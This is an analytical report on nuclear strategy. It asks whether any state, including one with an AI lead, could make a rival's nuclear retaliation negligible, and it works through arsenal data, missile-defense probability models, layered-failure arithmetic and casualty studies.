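# Whether any state could achieve near-perfect damage limitation against nuclear retaliation

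## What damage limitation means and what stands in its way

Damage limitation is the effort to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do to one's own country. A state can attack those weapons before launch, cut the links that carry the order to fire them, or shoot the missiles down in flight, and most serious plans combine all three. States have usually hoped to save some of their population. This report is about whether any state, including one with a large lead in artificial intelligence, could go much further and make another nuclear power's retaliation so small that it no longer mattered.

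The answer matters because the prospect of retaliation limits how far nuclear powers can coerce each other in peacetime. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. While both sides have that ability, striking first is close to suicidal, and a weaker state can hold out against a stronger one on anything it cares about enough. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there is a limit to how hard Washington can press Moscow, because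 Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If Russia could not retaliate, that limit would disappear.

Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, as opposed to attacks on cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate at all. Older writers often call it a "splendid first strike".

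Two states that can each wreck the other even after being hit first are in a situation of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD is better understood as a condition, though people often talk about it as a policy that a government adopts and could drop. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), the security scholars Glaser and Fetter recount how American officials gave up damage limitation as a declared mission once Soviet forces had become too large and too well protected, while the United States went on building weapons that could destroy Soviet ones. The vulnerability remained despite the change in declared policy. Chinese experts later complained that Washington would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. An answer would have clarified what the United States would try to do, but its success in limiting damage would still depend on how many warheads got through.

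### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The most modest aim is to reduce the damage somewhat. A nuclear war that kills 40 million people is better than one that kills 120 million, so a leader who believes the missiles are coming anyway has reason to limit the damage. Glaser and Fetter use "damage limitation" in roughly this sense, to mean a capability that would produce a meaningfully better outcome in an all-out nuclear war.

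A more ambitious aim is to deny the enemy assured destruction, meaning the ability to inflict a set, very high level of damage in retaliation under all circumstances. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, set that level at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The figures mostly reflected the point at which extra warheads stopped adding much damage, and did not come from any study of what Soviet leaders could bear. By this measure, a state can deny its enemy assured destruction and still lose tens of millions of people.

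Near-perfect damage limitation is a different thing again: with high confidence, no warhead or almost none arrives.

Officials have conflated these aims. Glaser and Fetter cite a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson in which Defense Secretary Clark Clifford wrote that if the United States could cut its own dead from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, by striking first and adding missile defenses, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent." They think this was probably wrong, and it is hard to think of anything a president would do if it meant losing 10 million Americans but would refuse to do if it meant losing 120 million. The difference between the aims is even clearer in China's case. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, and Glaser and Fetter judged that US forces could easily deny it assured destruction by McNamara's standard. They also thought there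 were very few actions, if any, that American leaders would take if they expected to lose even one city. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had said much the same in 1969.

A partial capability can make a state's threat to fight for an ally more believable, since the state has less to lose. But Glaser and Fetter add that it does little if the remaining damage still far outweighs whatever the two sides are fighting over. For retaliation to stop mattering, the capability has to meet the near-perfect standard. In that standard, "with high confidence" matters as much as "almost none", because a leader has to choose before knowing how the attack will turn out.

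### The weapons an attacker would have to deal with

The most widely used public counts of nuclear weapons come from Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and their co-workers. They publish through the Federation of American Scientists and also write the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so the two institutions' counts do not independently confirm each other. The figures below combine the SIPRI chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), with two longer country studies, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (both Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from a silo or a vehicle on land. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

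| | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 225 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | 120 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 | none |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Long-range nuclear bombers | 65 | about 60 | about 20 | none |

China's launchers outrun its warheads. Of the 475, perhaps 300 or so have missiles assigned to them.

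Nuclear arsenals differ even more in readiness than in size. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of the about 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles in January 2026 were on high alert, a little over a fifth. Nearly all of these were American or Russian. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to fire within minutes. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, and only about one in twenty may be on a missile on an ordinary day.

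The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines and enough missiles to arm 12. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* reported that around 2021, four or five of the 12 were on constant "hard alert" in their patrol areas. If that is still true, and the roughly 970 warheads now on submarines are spread evenly, about 320 to 400 are hidden at sea at any moment. Britain keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times. China's patrols are less regular. Satellite images from March 8, 2026 show its whole fleet in port, with four submarines at the naval base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard.

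Russia has about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles. If it tried to fire them all, and attack and defense together stopped 99 percent, about 16 would still arrive.

Silos are the easiest targets to find but the hardest to destroy. Commercial satellites can see them, but each is a reinforced shaft with a heavy lid, and breaking it open takes an accurate nuclear warhead, usually more than one to allow for failures. There are hundreds of silos, and China's new ones are about three kilometers apart. The attacker may also not know which silos hold missiles. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its 320 new desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in imagery from several commercial satellite companies. The missiles may also be gone before the warheads land, because a country can fire them after it detects an attack but before the attack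 arrives, which is called launch on warning. The United States and Russia have long kept that option, and the Pentagon thinks China is working toward it. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, since the same silos and satellites would also suit a country that only wanted to be able to launch quickly in a crisis.

A blast that would leave a silo intact can wreck a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, so the launcher's safety depends on not being found. Russia and China both use them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 104 launchers for the DF-31A family and 28 for the larger DF-41. Crews can hide launchers under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, but only after leaving the garrison, and Chinese launchers normally sit in garrisons with their warheads stored elsewhere. Glaser and Fetter point out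 that moving the warheads out by road and rail in a crisis would probably be recognizable, so an attacker might get both a warning and a chance to strike before the move was complete. Kristensen and colleagues see less danger in this. They argue that a surprise attack is unlikely and that a period of tension would give China time to put warheads on missiles. Once launchers are dispersed in tunnels across vast mountain areas, they consider it impossible to stop at least some from firing. They offer no calculation for that, so it should count as informed judgment. On either view, the force's vulnerability depends a good deal on whether the attack comes before the launchers are armed and dispersed.

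A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles. It is an easy target in port but extremely hard to find on patrol, because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound carries far, and the boats are built to make very little of it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are sometimes so hard to detect that they collide with each other. But Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that China's first Type 094 boats were about a hundred times louder than the stealthiest Russian and American ones. In a war, China would probably keep them in protected waters near home.

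Bombers on the ground are the most vulnerable of the four. Ukraine used conventionally armed drones to destroy seven Russian Tu-95 bombers in a single operation on June 1, 2025. With enough warning, bombers can scatter to other airfields, as Russia's have done since that attack, or take off and launch cruise missiles from far away. In a surprise attack, they would be parked at known airfields, and Russia's are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons.

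The variety of a state's nuclear forces provides much of their protection. A sensor that found every submarine would not stop silo missiles from being launched on warning. The first explosion or detected launch would also alert the remaining forces, so an attacker would need several quite different methods to work at nearly the same time.

### Three routes, and the three phases of flight

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, said a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the rival's weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to use them, or strengthening its own missile defenses until the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

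Destroying the weapons means dealing with everything in the previous section. Stopping the launch order involves far fewer people and places. In Russia, according to Kristensen and colleagues, probably only three people hold the briefcases that can authorize a launch, and an order from the president needs a second signature from one of the other two. China's system is also highly centralized. Governments know this centralization is a weak point and design their systems to compensate. One Russian missile regiment, at Yurya, apparently carries no nuclear warheads, and its missiles seem to serve as a backup transmitter for launch codes. Stopping the order also leaves the weapons intact, so they could still be launched if the attempt fails or works for only a few hours.

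Interception is the last chance to stop a missile, and the method depends on where the missile is in its flight. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents.

- In the **boost phase**, the first three to five minutes, the engines are burning. The missile is bright, fairly slow and still in one piece, so a single hit removes every warhead on it. But the interceptor has to be close by. For launch sites deep inside Russia or China, that mostly means space-based interceptors, weapons kept in orbit to hit missiles in flight. Since they circle the Earth, most are out of position at any moment. The number that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a launch is the absentee ratio.
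- In the **midcourse phase**, the longest, the warheads coast through space. There is more time to shoot and there are more things to shoot at, because in a vacuum a light decoy travels just like a heavy warhead. Russia's SS-18 missile has room for 14 objects, and Kristensen and colleagues believe it carries up to 10 warheads and uses the other four places for decoys.
- In the **terminal phase**, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. Air drag strips away the light decoys, but only a minute or so is left, and each battery can protect only a small area.

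Some weapons do not follow this sequence. Cruise missiles stay inside the atmosphere, and in 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that flew around the world before coming down near its target.

A state would presumably use all three routes at once, as layers. Leakage is the share or number of warheads that get through every layer. The layers work best together when they fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, a single cause, such as an unforeseen decoy, makes many interceptors or several layers fail together.

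The evidence on whether damage limitation could work comes from probability models, studies of nuclear effects, government archives, simulated attacks, records of hunts for launchers and submarines, interceptor tests, cost estimates, the behavior of rivals, and forecasts about AI. Much of the information that would settle the question is secret, including where submarines patrol, how far sensors reach, and what war plans assume. A navy that had learned to track every enemy submarine would have strong reasons to hide it, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none has. Even basic weapons counts are becoming less certain. Russia last shared treaty data on its strategic forces in September 2022, and New START, the treaty that required the exchange, expired in February 2026. Official estimates are not a reliable substitute. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that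 China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

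## Probability models: how small leaks add up across layers

Set the secrecy aside for a moment and suppose an attacker knew exactly how well each part of its plan would work. The simplest model takes the enemy's warheads and multiplies by the share that gets past each step:

> arrivals = warheads × (1 − share destroyed before launch) × (1 − share intercepted)

If an enemy has 600 warheads ready to fire and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, 30 are left. If interceptors then stop 90 percent of those, 3 arrive. Both rates are higher than an attacker could realistically expect, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

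Three is only the average. Each warhead has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 chance of getting through, or 1 in 200, and the number of arrivals varies from one imagined war to the next. If the warheads' fates are independent, meaning that what happens to one has no bearing on the others, then

> chance that none arrives = (1 − leak probability) to the power of the number of warheads

which here is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. (The chance of five or more arrivals is about 18 percent.) So an attacker that could expect to stop 99.5 percent of a rival's arsenal would still take at least one nuclear hit in 19 wars out of 20.

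For a 95 percent chance that no warhead arrives, the leak has to fall to about 1 in 11,700 per warhead, nearly 60 times lower. If only the interceptors improved, they would have to stop 99.83 percent of the warheads that reached them. If the first strike and the interceptors were equally effective, each would have to work about 99.1 percent of the time. This is a fair reason to take near-perfect damage limitation seriously, because engineers do reach 99 percent with some machines, though it is hard, and multiplying the two layers' leak rates gives the much lower rate required. However, the assumptions behind that multiplication are a problem.

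### Salvos, and the limit on what they can do

Most public discussion of interceptor numbers uses some version of the model in Dean Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999). Its basic quantity is the single-shot kill probability, *k*, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys a warhead that the defense has already found and correctly identified. If the defense fires *n* interceptors at a warhead and their failures are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

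Before any of that can happen, the defense has to detect the warhead, track it accurately, recognize it as a warhead and pass the data to the interceptors. Wilkening puts all of this into one shared factor, P(track). When it goes wrong, every shot at that warhead is wasted, or the defense never fires. The chance of stopping one warhead is therefore

> K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ]

and the chance of stopping all *W* of them is K multiplied by itself *W* times.

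The optimism comes from the part in square brackets. Designers in the late 1990s hoped for a *k* of about 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.80, four independent shots all miss only 0.2⁴ of the time, or 1 in 625. In the running example, where 30 warheads survive the first strike, that miss rate alone would give a 95 percent chance that none arrives. On paper, then, about 120 such interceptors, combined with a first strike that leaves only 30 warheads, meet the near-perfect standard.

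Some official confidence probably rests on the same arithmetic. In 2010 the head of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the chance of stopping a single ICBM from Iran was "well in the high 90s". Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) inferred from the testimony that the agency planned to fire four interceptors at each missile, and found that a hit rate of only about 60 percent per shot would support the claim. For the same chance of stopping all of seven missiles, the hit rate per shot would have to be 75 percent.

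Wilkening thought that someone optimistic about new sensors might expect P(track) to be above 0.95 against simple missiles, and perhaps above 0.99. With the tracking factor included and four shots at 0.80, the chance that none of the 600 arrives drops from 95 percent to 71 percent if P(track) is 0.99, and to 21 percent if it is 0.95. Extra interceptors hardly help. At a P(track) of 0.99, going from four shots to eight cuts the leak through the defense from 1.16 percent to 1.00 percent, and more shots cannot take it below 1 percent. In Wilkening's own example, a defense facing 10 warheads without decoys needs a P(track) of at least 0.978 for an 80 percent chance of stopping them all, however good the interceptors are. For a 95 percent chance against the 30 survivors here, P(track) would have to exceed 0.998.

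Decoys weaken the defense further because it must decide how closely an object has to resemble a warhead before firing at it. A stricter rule lets more real warheads through because they are mistaken for decoys, while a looser rule wastes more interceptors on decoys. If each of the 30 surviving warheads comes with nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell apart from it, firing four times at every object takes 1,200 interceptors. Wilkening treats four shots per object as a reasonable upper bound, partly because the system must track every interceptor in flight and partly because a later interceptor may home in on an earlier one by mistake.

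The Pentagon's stated goal for national missile defense in the 1990s was 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack. Wilkening calculated that, against 20 warheads, meeting this goal is equivalent to roughly a two-in-three chance that none gets through.

### When layers fail together

A second layer with its own sensors has another chance to recognize warheads that the first layer missed, so layering is the natural way around the tracking limit. Three layers that each stop 80 percent of what they face would leak 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. An 80 percent layer is plausible, at least against easy targets. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) puts the share of Iran's crude, conventionally armed missiles that defenders stopped in 2024 at 70 to 80 percent. Against all 600 warheads, with no first strike, three such layers would let through about 5.

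The 0.8 percent figure holds only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. *Simple ballistic-missile-defense model to help decision makers* assumes this when it describes layered defense as "a succession of independent systems". If 10 percent of the warheads instead travel with a decoy good enough to fool all three layers, each layer can still stop 80 percent overall if it misses one in nine of the remaining warheads. But the total leak is now a little over 10 percent, and about 61 warheads arrive instead of 5. Testing the three layers separately would not reveal this, because no single layer has become worse.

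Even a milder dependence between layers increases leakage. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a general treatment of layered security, multiplies the failure rate of each added layer by a dependence factor, which is greater than one when defenses tend to fail together. With a factor of 2, three layers that are each 80 percent effective leak 3.2 percent, four times the 0.8 percent they would leak if they failed independently. As the factor rises, adding layers becomes a poorer substitute for improving each one.

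As each layer improves, failures common to all the layers make up a larger share of the remaining risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the same effect in particle accelerator protection, where even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk if separate barriers seldom fail on their own. In Wilkening's two-layer case, if each layer stops 97 percent of warheads, the two together stop about 99.9 percent and have roughly a 90 percent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. Adding a 1 percent chance per warhead of a failure common to both layers lowers the chance of stopping all 100 to about one in three. For a two-layer defense of allied cities against 100 warheads, Wilkening found that shared errors had to stay below about 0.1 percent for the results to hold, and noted that there are few ways to test for them under realistic wartime conditions.

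In the running example, the effect of a 5 percent common-mode failure depends on what the 5 percent applies to. If 5 percent of the warheads have a feature that hides them from every interceptor, the interception rate falls from 90 to 85.5 percent. On average, 4.35 warheads arrive instead of 3, and the chance that none arrive drops from 4.9 to 1.3 percent. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that the whole defense fails on the day, the average is also 4.35, but about 3 warheads arrive in 19 wars out of 20 and all 30 survivors arrive in the twentieth. The chance that none arrive falls only to 4.7 percent, because it was already so low.

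The risk that all the interceptors fail together matters more when the defense otherwise works very well. A leak rate of 1 in 11,700 gave a 95 percent chance that no warheads would arrive. Adding a 5 percent chance of total failure lowers that to about 90 percent. Even if the interceptors were otherwise perfect, the chance would be only 95 percent.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) names two plausible causes of such a failure that extra interceptors would not fix: a common design flaw and an inability to pick out the warhead from the objects around it. It also describes how a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create an electrically charged region more than 400 kilometers wide, which radars would have difficulty seeing through. This would weaken every layer that relied on those radars at the same time.

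Software is another candidate. In *SDI* (1988), a study of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90 percent or more of the system's performance. In the example, a 90 percent loss would cut interception from 90 percent to 9, and about 27 of the 30 survivors would arrive. The office didn't put a number on the probability, so its judgment can't go directly into the formula. The program's officials thought the software problems were manageable, and pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defenses without complete system tests.

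The Heritage Foundation, which supported the program, published *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. It compared a highly centralized communication network to Christmas lights wired in series, where one dead bulb takes out the string, and recommended decentralized control with several kinds of link. This design protects well against a broken link or a destroyed command post. It helps less when computers misidentify targets, because fifty computers that use the same rule for telling warheads from decoys will all make the same mistake.

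The number of interceptors needed also depends on how well the first strike works. Suppose the attacker expects 30 warheads to survive and buys 120 interceptors, but the enemy launches on warning and the strike hits empty silos. All 600 warheads are now in flight. If each interceptor can hit only one target, at least 480 warheads get through even if every interceptor hits. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, calls saturation the "Achilles' heel" of many missile defenses. Davis also shows how much the enemy's choice of targets matters. If ten targets have one perfect interceptor each, an enemy with ten perfect missiles can destroy five of the targets by sending two missiles at each.

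### Survival in clumps

The calculations so far have mostly treated each warhead's survival as independent of the others. But warheads share missiles, submarines and bases, so they tend to survive or be destroyed in groups.

If five missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one before it fires, the chance of sinking all five is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. That leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one survives with all its missiles.

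If all 600 warheads of the running example are on those five boats, 120 on each, the average number of survivors is still 30, and the average number of arrivals after 90 percent interception is still 3. But three arrivals is no longer a typical result. Nothing arrives in 77 percent of wars. In about 20 percent, one boat survives and roughly 12 of its warheads get through, and in the remaining 2 percent or so, two or more boats survive.

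Clumping therefore raises the chance of a clean result from 5 percent to 77 percent, an advantage for the attacker that pessimists tend to leave out. An enemy with all its weapons on five boats is easier to disarm completely than one with 600 scattered trucks, if the attacker has the same 95 percent chance against each boat or truck. But missing one boat means a dozen explosions. A 95 percent chance of sinking all five requires a 99 percent chance against each boat, assuming the hunts succeed or fail independently. If all five hunts depend on one method of detection and it fails, all five boats survive and about 60 warheads arrive.

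Davis uses naval minefields to explain why analysts miss links between risks. Each ship that enters a minefield seems to face a separate risk, but the mines stay in place, so a route that was safe for one ship is probably safe for the next. Studies that model this dependence properly often find that results cluster around several very different outcomes. The average falls somewhere between them, so a planner who considers only the average may be relying on a result that almost never happens.

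The attacker's weapons are linked in the same way. When a missile fails, all the warheads on it fail, so planners in the 1970s aimed warheads from different missiles at the same silo. They also had to worry about "fratricide", in which the blast and debris from one warhead ruin the next to arrive. Davis considers 1,000 silos, missiles that are 85 percent reliable and a 65 percent chance that a working warhead destroys its silo. With two independent warheads per silo, about 200 silos would survive. If the first explosion always spoiled the second attempt, about 450 would survive.

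### How many tests it would take

A leader who wants high confidence needs evidence for all of these probabilities. Suppose the claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about *n* = 3,000. So it takes about 3,000 straight successes to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one try fails, it takes about 4,700 tries in total.

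American tests of interceptors against long-range missiles cost $200 million to $300 million each, according to the American Physical Society, so 3,000 tests would cost $600 billion to $900 billion. The actual record is 11 hits in 20 tests, which is statistically consistent with a true hit rate of about 32 to 77 percent. At those rates, four independent shots would stop a given warhead 78 to 99.7 percent of the time. The chance of stopping all 30 surviving warheads would then be between less than 1 in 1,000 and 92 percent, a range too wide to be of much use in deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

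Engineers seldom establish reliability this way. They test components separately, which is far cheaper, and combine the results in simulations. In the running example, showing a leak of 1 in 11,700 directly would take about 35,000 straight successes, but showing that two steps each fail less than about once in 108 tries takes only around 320 straight successes per step. This saving depends entirely on multiplying the two failure rates, which is valid only if the steps fail independently. That assumption is in doubt, and testing the steps separately cannot confirm it.

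A hundred successful interceptions of one familiar decoy are strong evidence of how the interceptor performs against that decoy, but weak evidence of how it would perform against a new one. For estimating the risk of a failure that would affect the whole system at once, each full rehearsal counts as a single trial. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this risk is below 5 percent would take 59 successful rehearsals in a row, each against an opponent free to try something new. The state would also need to rehearse its first strike, which is difficult because the targets are its adversary's submarines and launchers.

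### What layers do achieve, and why arsenal size matters so much

Even partly dependent layers usually leak less together than any one of them would alone, and they can make each other more effective in ways that the simple formula leaves out. A first strike that removes 95 percent of the warheads cuts their number by a factor of 20, so a defense that had one interceptor for every five warheads can now fire four at each survivor. The smaller attack also makes tracking easier for the radars, since Wilkening lists large simultaneous attacks among the things that degrade it.

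The Strategic Defense Initiative's planners hoped to exploit this with a scheme called adaptive preferential defense. Space weapons would thin out a Soviet attack at random, and ground-based interceptors would then protect the targets with the fewest warheads still heading for them. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, 1,000 perfect interceptors face 2,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest. The interceptors would save about 312 targets if fired at random and about 666 if they protected the lightly attacked targets first. That is an excellent result for missile silos, but it does not carry over to cities, because the defense gains its advantage by giving up the other third of the targets.

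38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* calculates how much a second layer helps against 50 warheads. If each layer fires two interceptors per warhead, a 90 percent chance of no leaks requires each interceptor to have a hit rate of about 95 percent with one layer, or 79 percent with two. By the same calculation, a single layer firing four interceptors per warhead would do just as well. A real second layer improves on that only to the extent that its sensors and weaknesses differ from those of the first.

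The strongest argument on the optimists' side is about arsenal size. The number of warheads is the exponent in the formula, so a small arsenal changes the answer far more than a modest improvement in interceptors could. Here is the running example again, with 50 warheads alongside the 600:

| | 600 warheads | 50 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the first strike, on average | 30 | 2.5 |
| Arrivals, on average | 3 | 0.25 |
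| Chance that none arrives | 5% | 78% |
| The same, if 5% of warheads evade every interceptor | 1% | 70% |
| The same, with a 5% chance that the whole defense fails | 5% | 74% |
| Leak per warhead needed for a 95% chance of none | 1 in 11,700 | 1 in 975 |

A first strike and a defense that each worked 97 percent of the time, independently of each other, would meet the near-perfect standard against 50 warheads. The few warheads that survived the strike would also be within the range that some analysts have thought a defense could manage. *How Much Ballistic Missile Defense Is Enough?* concluded that a defense with 100 interceptors should be able to stop between 10 and 20 apparent warheads, including decoys, if it performed as assumed. The American Physical Society doubts that current interceptors can cope with decoys, but it still expects the planned American inventory to be much larger than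 the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. Because of this difference in scale, Glaser and Fetter could write in 2016 that damage limitation had looked virtually infeasible against the Soviet Union but was "not clearly out of reach" against China.

They had meaningful damage limitation in mind, which is a lower standard than near-perfect protection. A 78 percent chance that nothing arrives still leaves a 22 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion. The odds are especially sensitive to warheads surviving in groups when the arsenal is small. If a submarine carrying 12 of the 50 warheads escapes the first strike, the chance that nothing arrives falls from 78 percent to about 23 percent.

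The smaller state can also build more warheads. If the first strike and the defense work exactly as well as before, the chance that no warhead arrives is 61 percent with an arsenal of 100 and 37 percent with 200. China has been building more warheads but keeps most of them in storage, so an attacker's odds would depend heavily on how many China could load onto missiles before the strike.

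## Studies of nuclear effects: what a few surviving warheads would do

In the running example, an attacker facing 50 warheads still had a 22 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. How much that should worry a leader depends on how much harm one explosion would do and how fast the harm grows as more warheads get through.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) estimates that an attack on a single city could cause anywhere from 220,000 deaths and 420,000 injuries to 2.5 million deaths and 1.1 million injuries. The toll depends on the size of the weapon, the height of the explosion, the weather, the time of day and how well people had prepared. Even with the rest of the country intact and sending help, hospitals could not cope, and many of the injured would die.

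Three Princeton researchers, Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, estimated in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986) that detonating a one-megaton warhead over the center of each of the 100 largest American urban areas would kill up to 56 million people, or more than half a million per warhead. A hundred warheads was about 1 percent of the Soviet strategic arsenal at the time, so they concluded that even a defense that was 99 percent effective might not prevent a catastrophe. They also found that aiming the warheads at bomber bases, naval ports, weapons depots and command posts instead could still kill more than 10 million people, because so many of those sites are next to cities.

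### McNamara's threshold and the problem of fire

US analysts calculated that it would take 200 one-megaton warheads to meet McNamara's standard of destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In such a calculation, the first warheads fall on the largest cities and later ones on smaller and smaller towns, so warheads beyond the first 200 add little damage. Glaser and Fetter point out that this leaves open how much worse each further increment of damage would be for the country that suffered it.

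A loose threshold was enough for McNamara because he aimed to show that damage limitation was infeasible. The United States could not hold the damage from Soviet retaliation down to even that very high level, so a stricter standard would have given the same answer. But a loose threshold is a problem for anyone arguing that damage limitation *is* feasible, because it makes the task look easier than it is.

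The figure of 200 also left out most of the effects of fire. Government analysts took the casualty rate at Hiroshima for each level of blast pressure, calculated how far from a larger explosion the same pressure would occur, and assumed the same casualty rate there. The distance at which a given blast pressure occurs grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield. A one-megaton warhead is about 67 times as powerful as the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about four times as far. On that scaling, the radius of Hiroshima's burned area would grow from about 2 kilometers to about 8.

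Daugherty and colleagues thought the fire could spread much further. The winds behind the blast last longer with a bigger weapon, and in clear air the heat can start fires well beyond 8 kilometers. Following work by the physicist Theodore Postol, they assumed that the separate fires would merge before people could get out. For fire radii from 8 to 15 kilometers, they assumed that everyone inside died, except in the outermost 2 kilometers, where half did. These assumptions gave 1.5 to about 4 times as many deaths as the blast method.

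The same three researchers later applied fire effects to McNamara's question. As Glaser and Fetter report the results, 70 one-megaton weapons would kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and 40 would kill 20 percent of Americans. (These figures cover people only, not industry, so the comparison with 200 is a little rough.)

No one has seen what a megaton-sized weapon does to a modern city, and the fire estimates are less certain than they appear. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, warns that past city fires may be poor guides because building materials, street layouts and fire codes have changed. Blast can put out fires as well as start them, and no one knows how much firefighters could do. If modern cities burn less readily than Daugherty and colleagues assumed, it would take more than 40 warheads to kill a fifth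 of Americans, but the number needed would still be a small fraction of the Russian arsenal.

### Ten cities or forty megatons

Glaser and Fetter set their own threshold as a range, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to 40 equivalent megatons on American cities. The upper end is McNamara's standard corrected for fire. Equivalent megatons measure warheads by the area their blast destroys, which grows more slowly than yield. A 200-kiloton warhead counts as about a third of a one-megaton warhead, so 40 equivalent megatons is about 117 warheads of 200 kilotons each.

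Ten 200-kiloton warheads come to only 3.4 equivalent megatons, less than a tenth of the upper figure. But if detonated on the centers of the ten largest American cities, they would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's GDP. The rest of the country depends on those areas for services such as ports, fuel and communications. If the failure of some of these systems caused others to fail, total deaths could far exceed those from blast and fire.

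The National Academies committee also expected failures to cascade through supply chains, finance and communications, but it did no modeling of its own and judged the existing models too limited to show how far the damage would spread. So the lower threshold is partly a guess about how fragile a modern economy is, though it seems a reasonable one, given that nobody has tested the alternative.

Glaser and Fetter describe three possible meanings of a damage threshold. It could be the level of loss beyond which further destruction no longer makes the outcome meaningfully worse. It could be the point at which the country could no longer recover in anything like its present form, which raises difficult questions about how fast and in what respects it would have to recover. Or it could be the level above which reducing the damage isn't worth even a small increase in the chance of war.

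A made-up example shows why the last of these matters. Suppose a war would kill 120 million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening. New counterforce weapons would cut the deaths to 100 million, but would also make the other side nervous enough to raise the chance of war to 1.5 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. Glaser and Fetter think it is very difficult to calculate the point at which the added risk of war outweighs the lives saved, because analysts disagree about how damage-limitation forces affect the probability of war.

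### What would deter a leader

Bundy, like many people, found this sort of accounting absurd. In 1969 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that think-tank analysts could set "acceptable" damage in the tens of millions of lives, but they were living in an unreal world. Real political leaders, he argued, would recognize in advance that a decision that lost them one city was a catastrophic blunder, and "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history."

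Glaser and Fetter largely agree with Bundy, but still think that a capability that left ten or more American cities in ruins could count as meaningful damage limitation. These views are compatible because they concern different decisions. A leader considering whether to start a conflict can compare risking retaliation with not acting, and the prospect of losing one city is usually reason enough not to act. In a severe crisis, a leader who believes an all-out attack may be coming can no longer count on safety by not acting. The choice is then between risking a first strike by the enemy and striking first, which would certainly bring weaker retaliation, and it matters a great deal whether that retaliation kills 20 million people or 100 million.

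*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* (1968) confused these two decisions. Cutting American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million would matter enormously once a war had begun, but it would hardly make starting one more attractive. The cut was also hypothetical, because the memorandum concluded that a strategically significant damage-limiting capability against the Soviet Union did not appear feasible with the technology of the day and at an acceptable cost.

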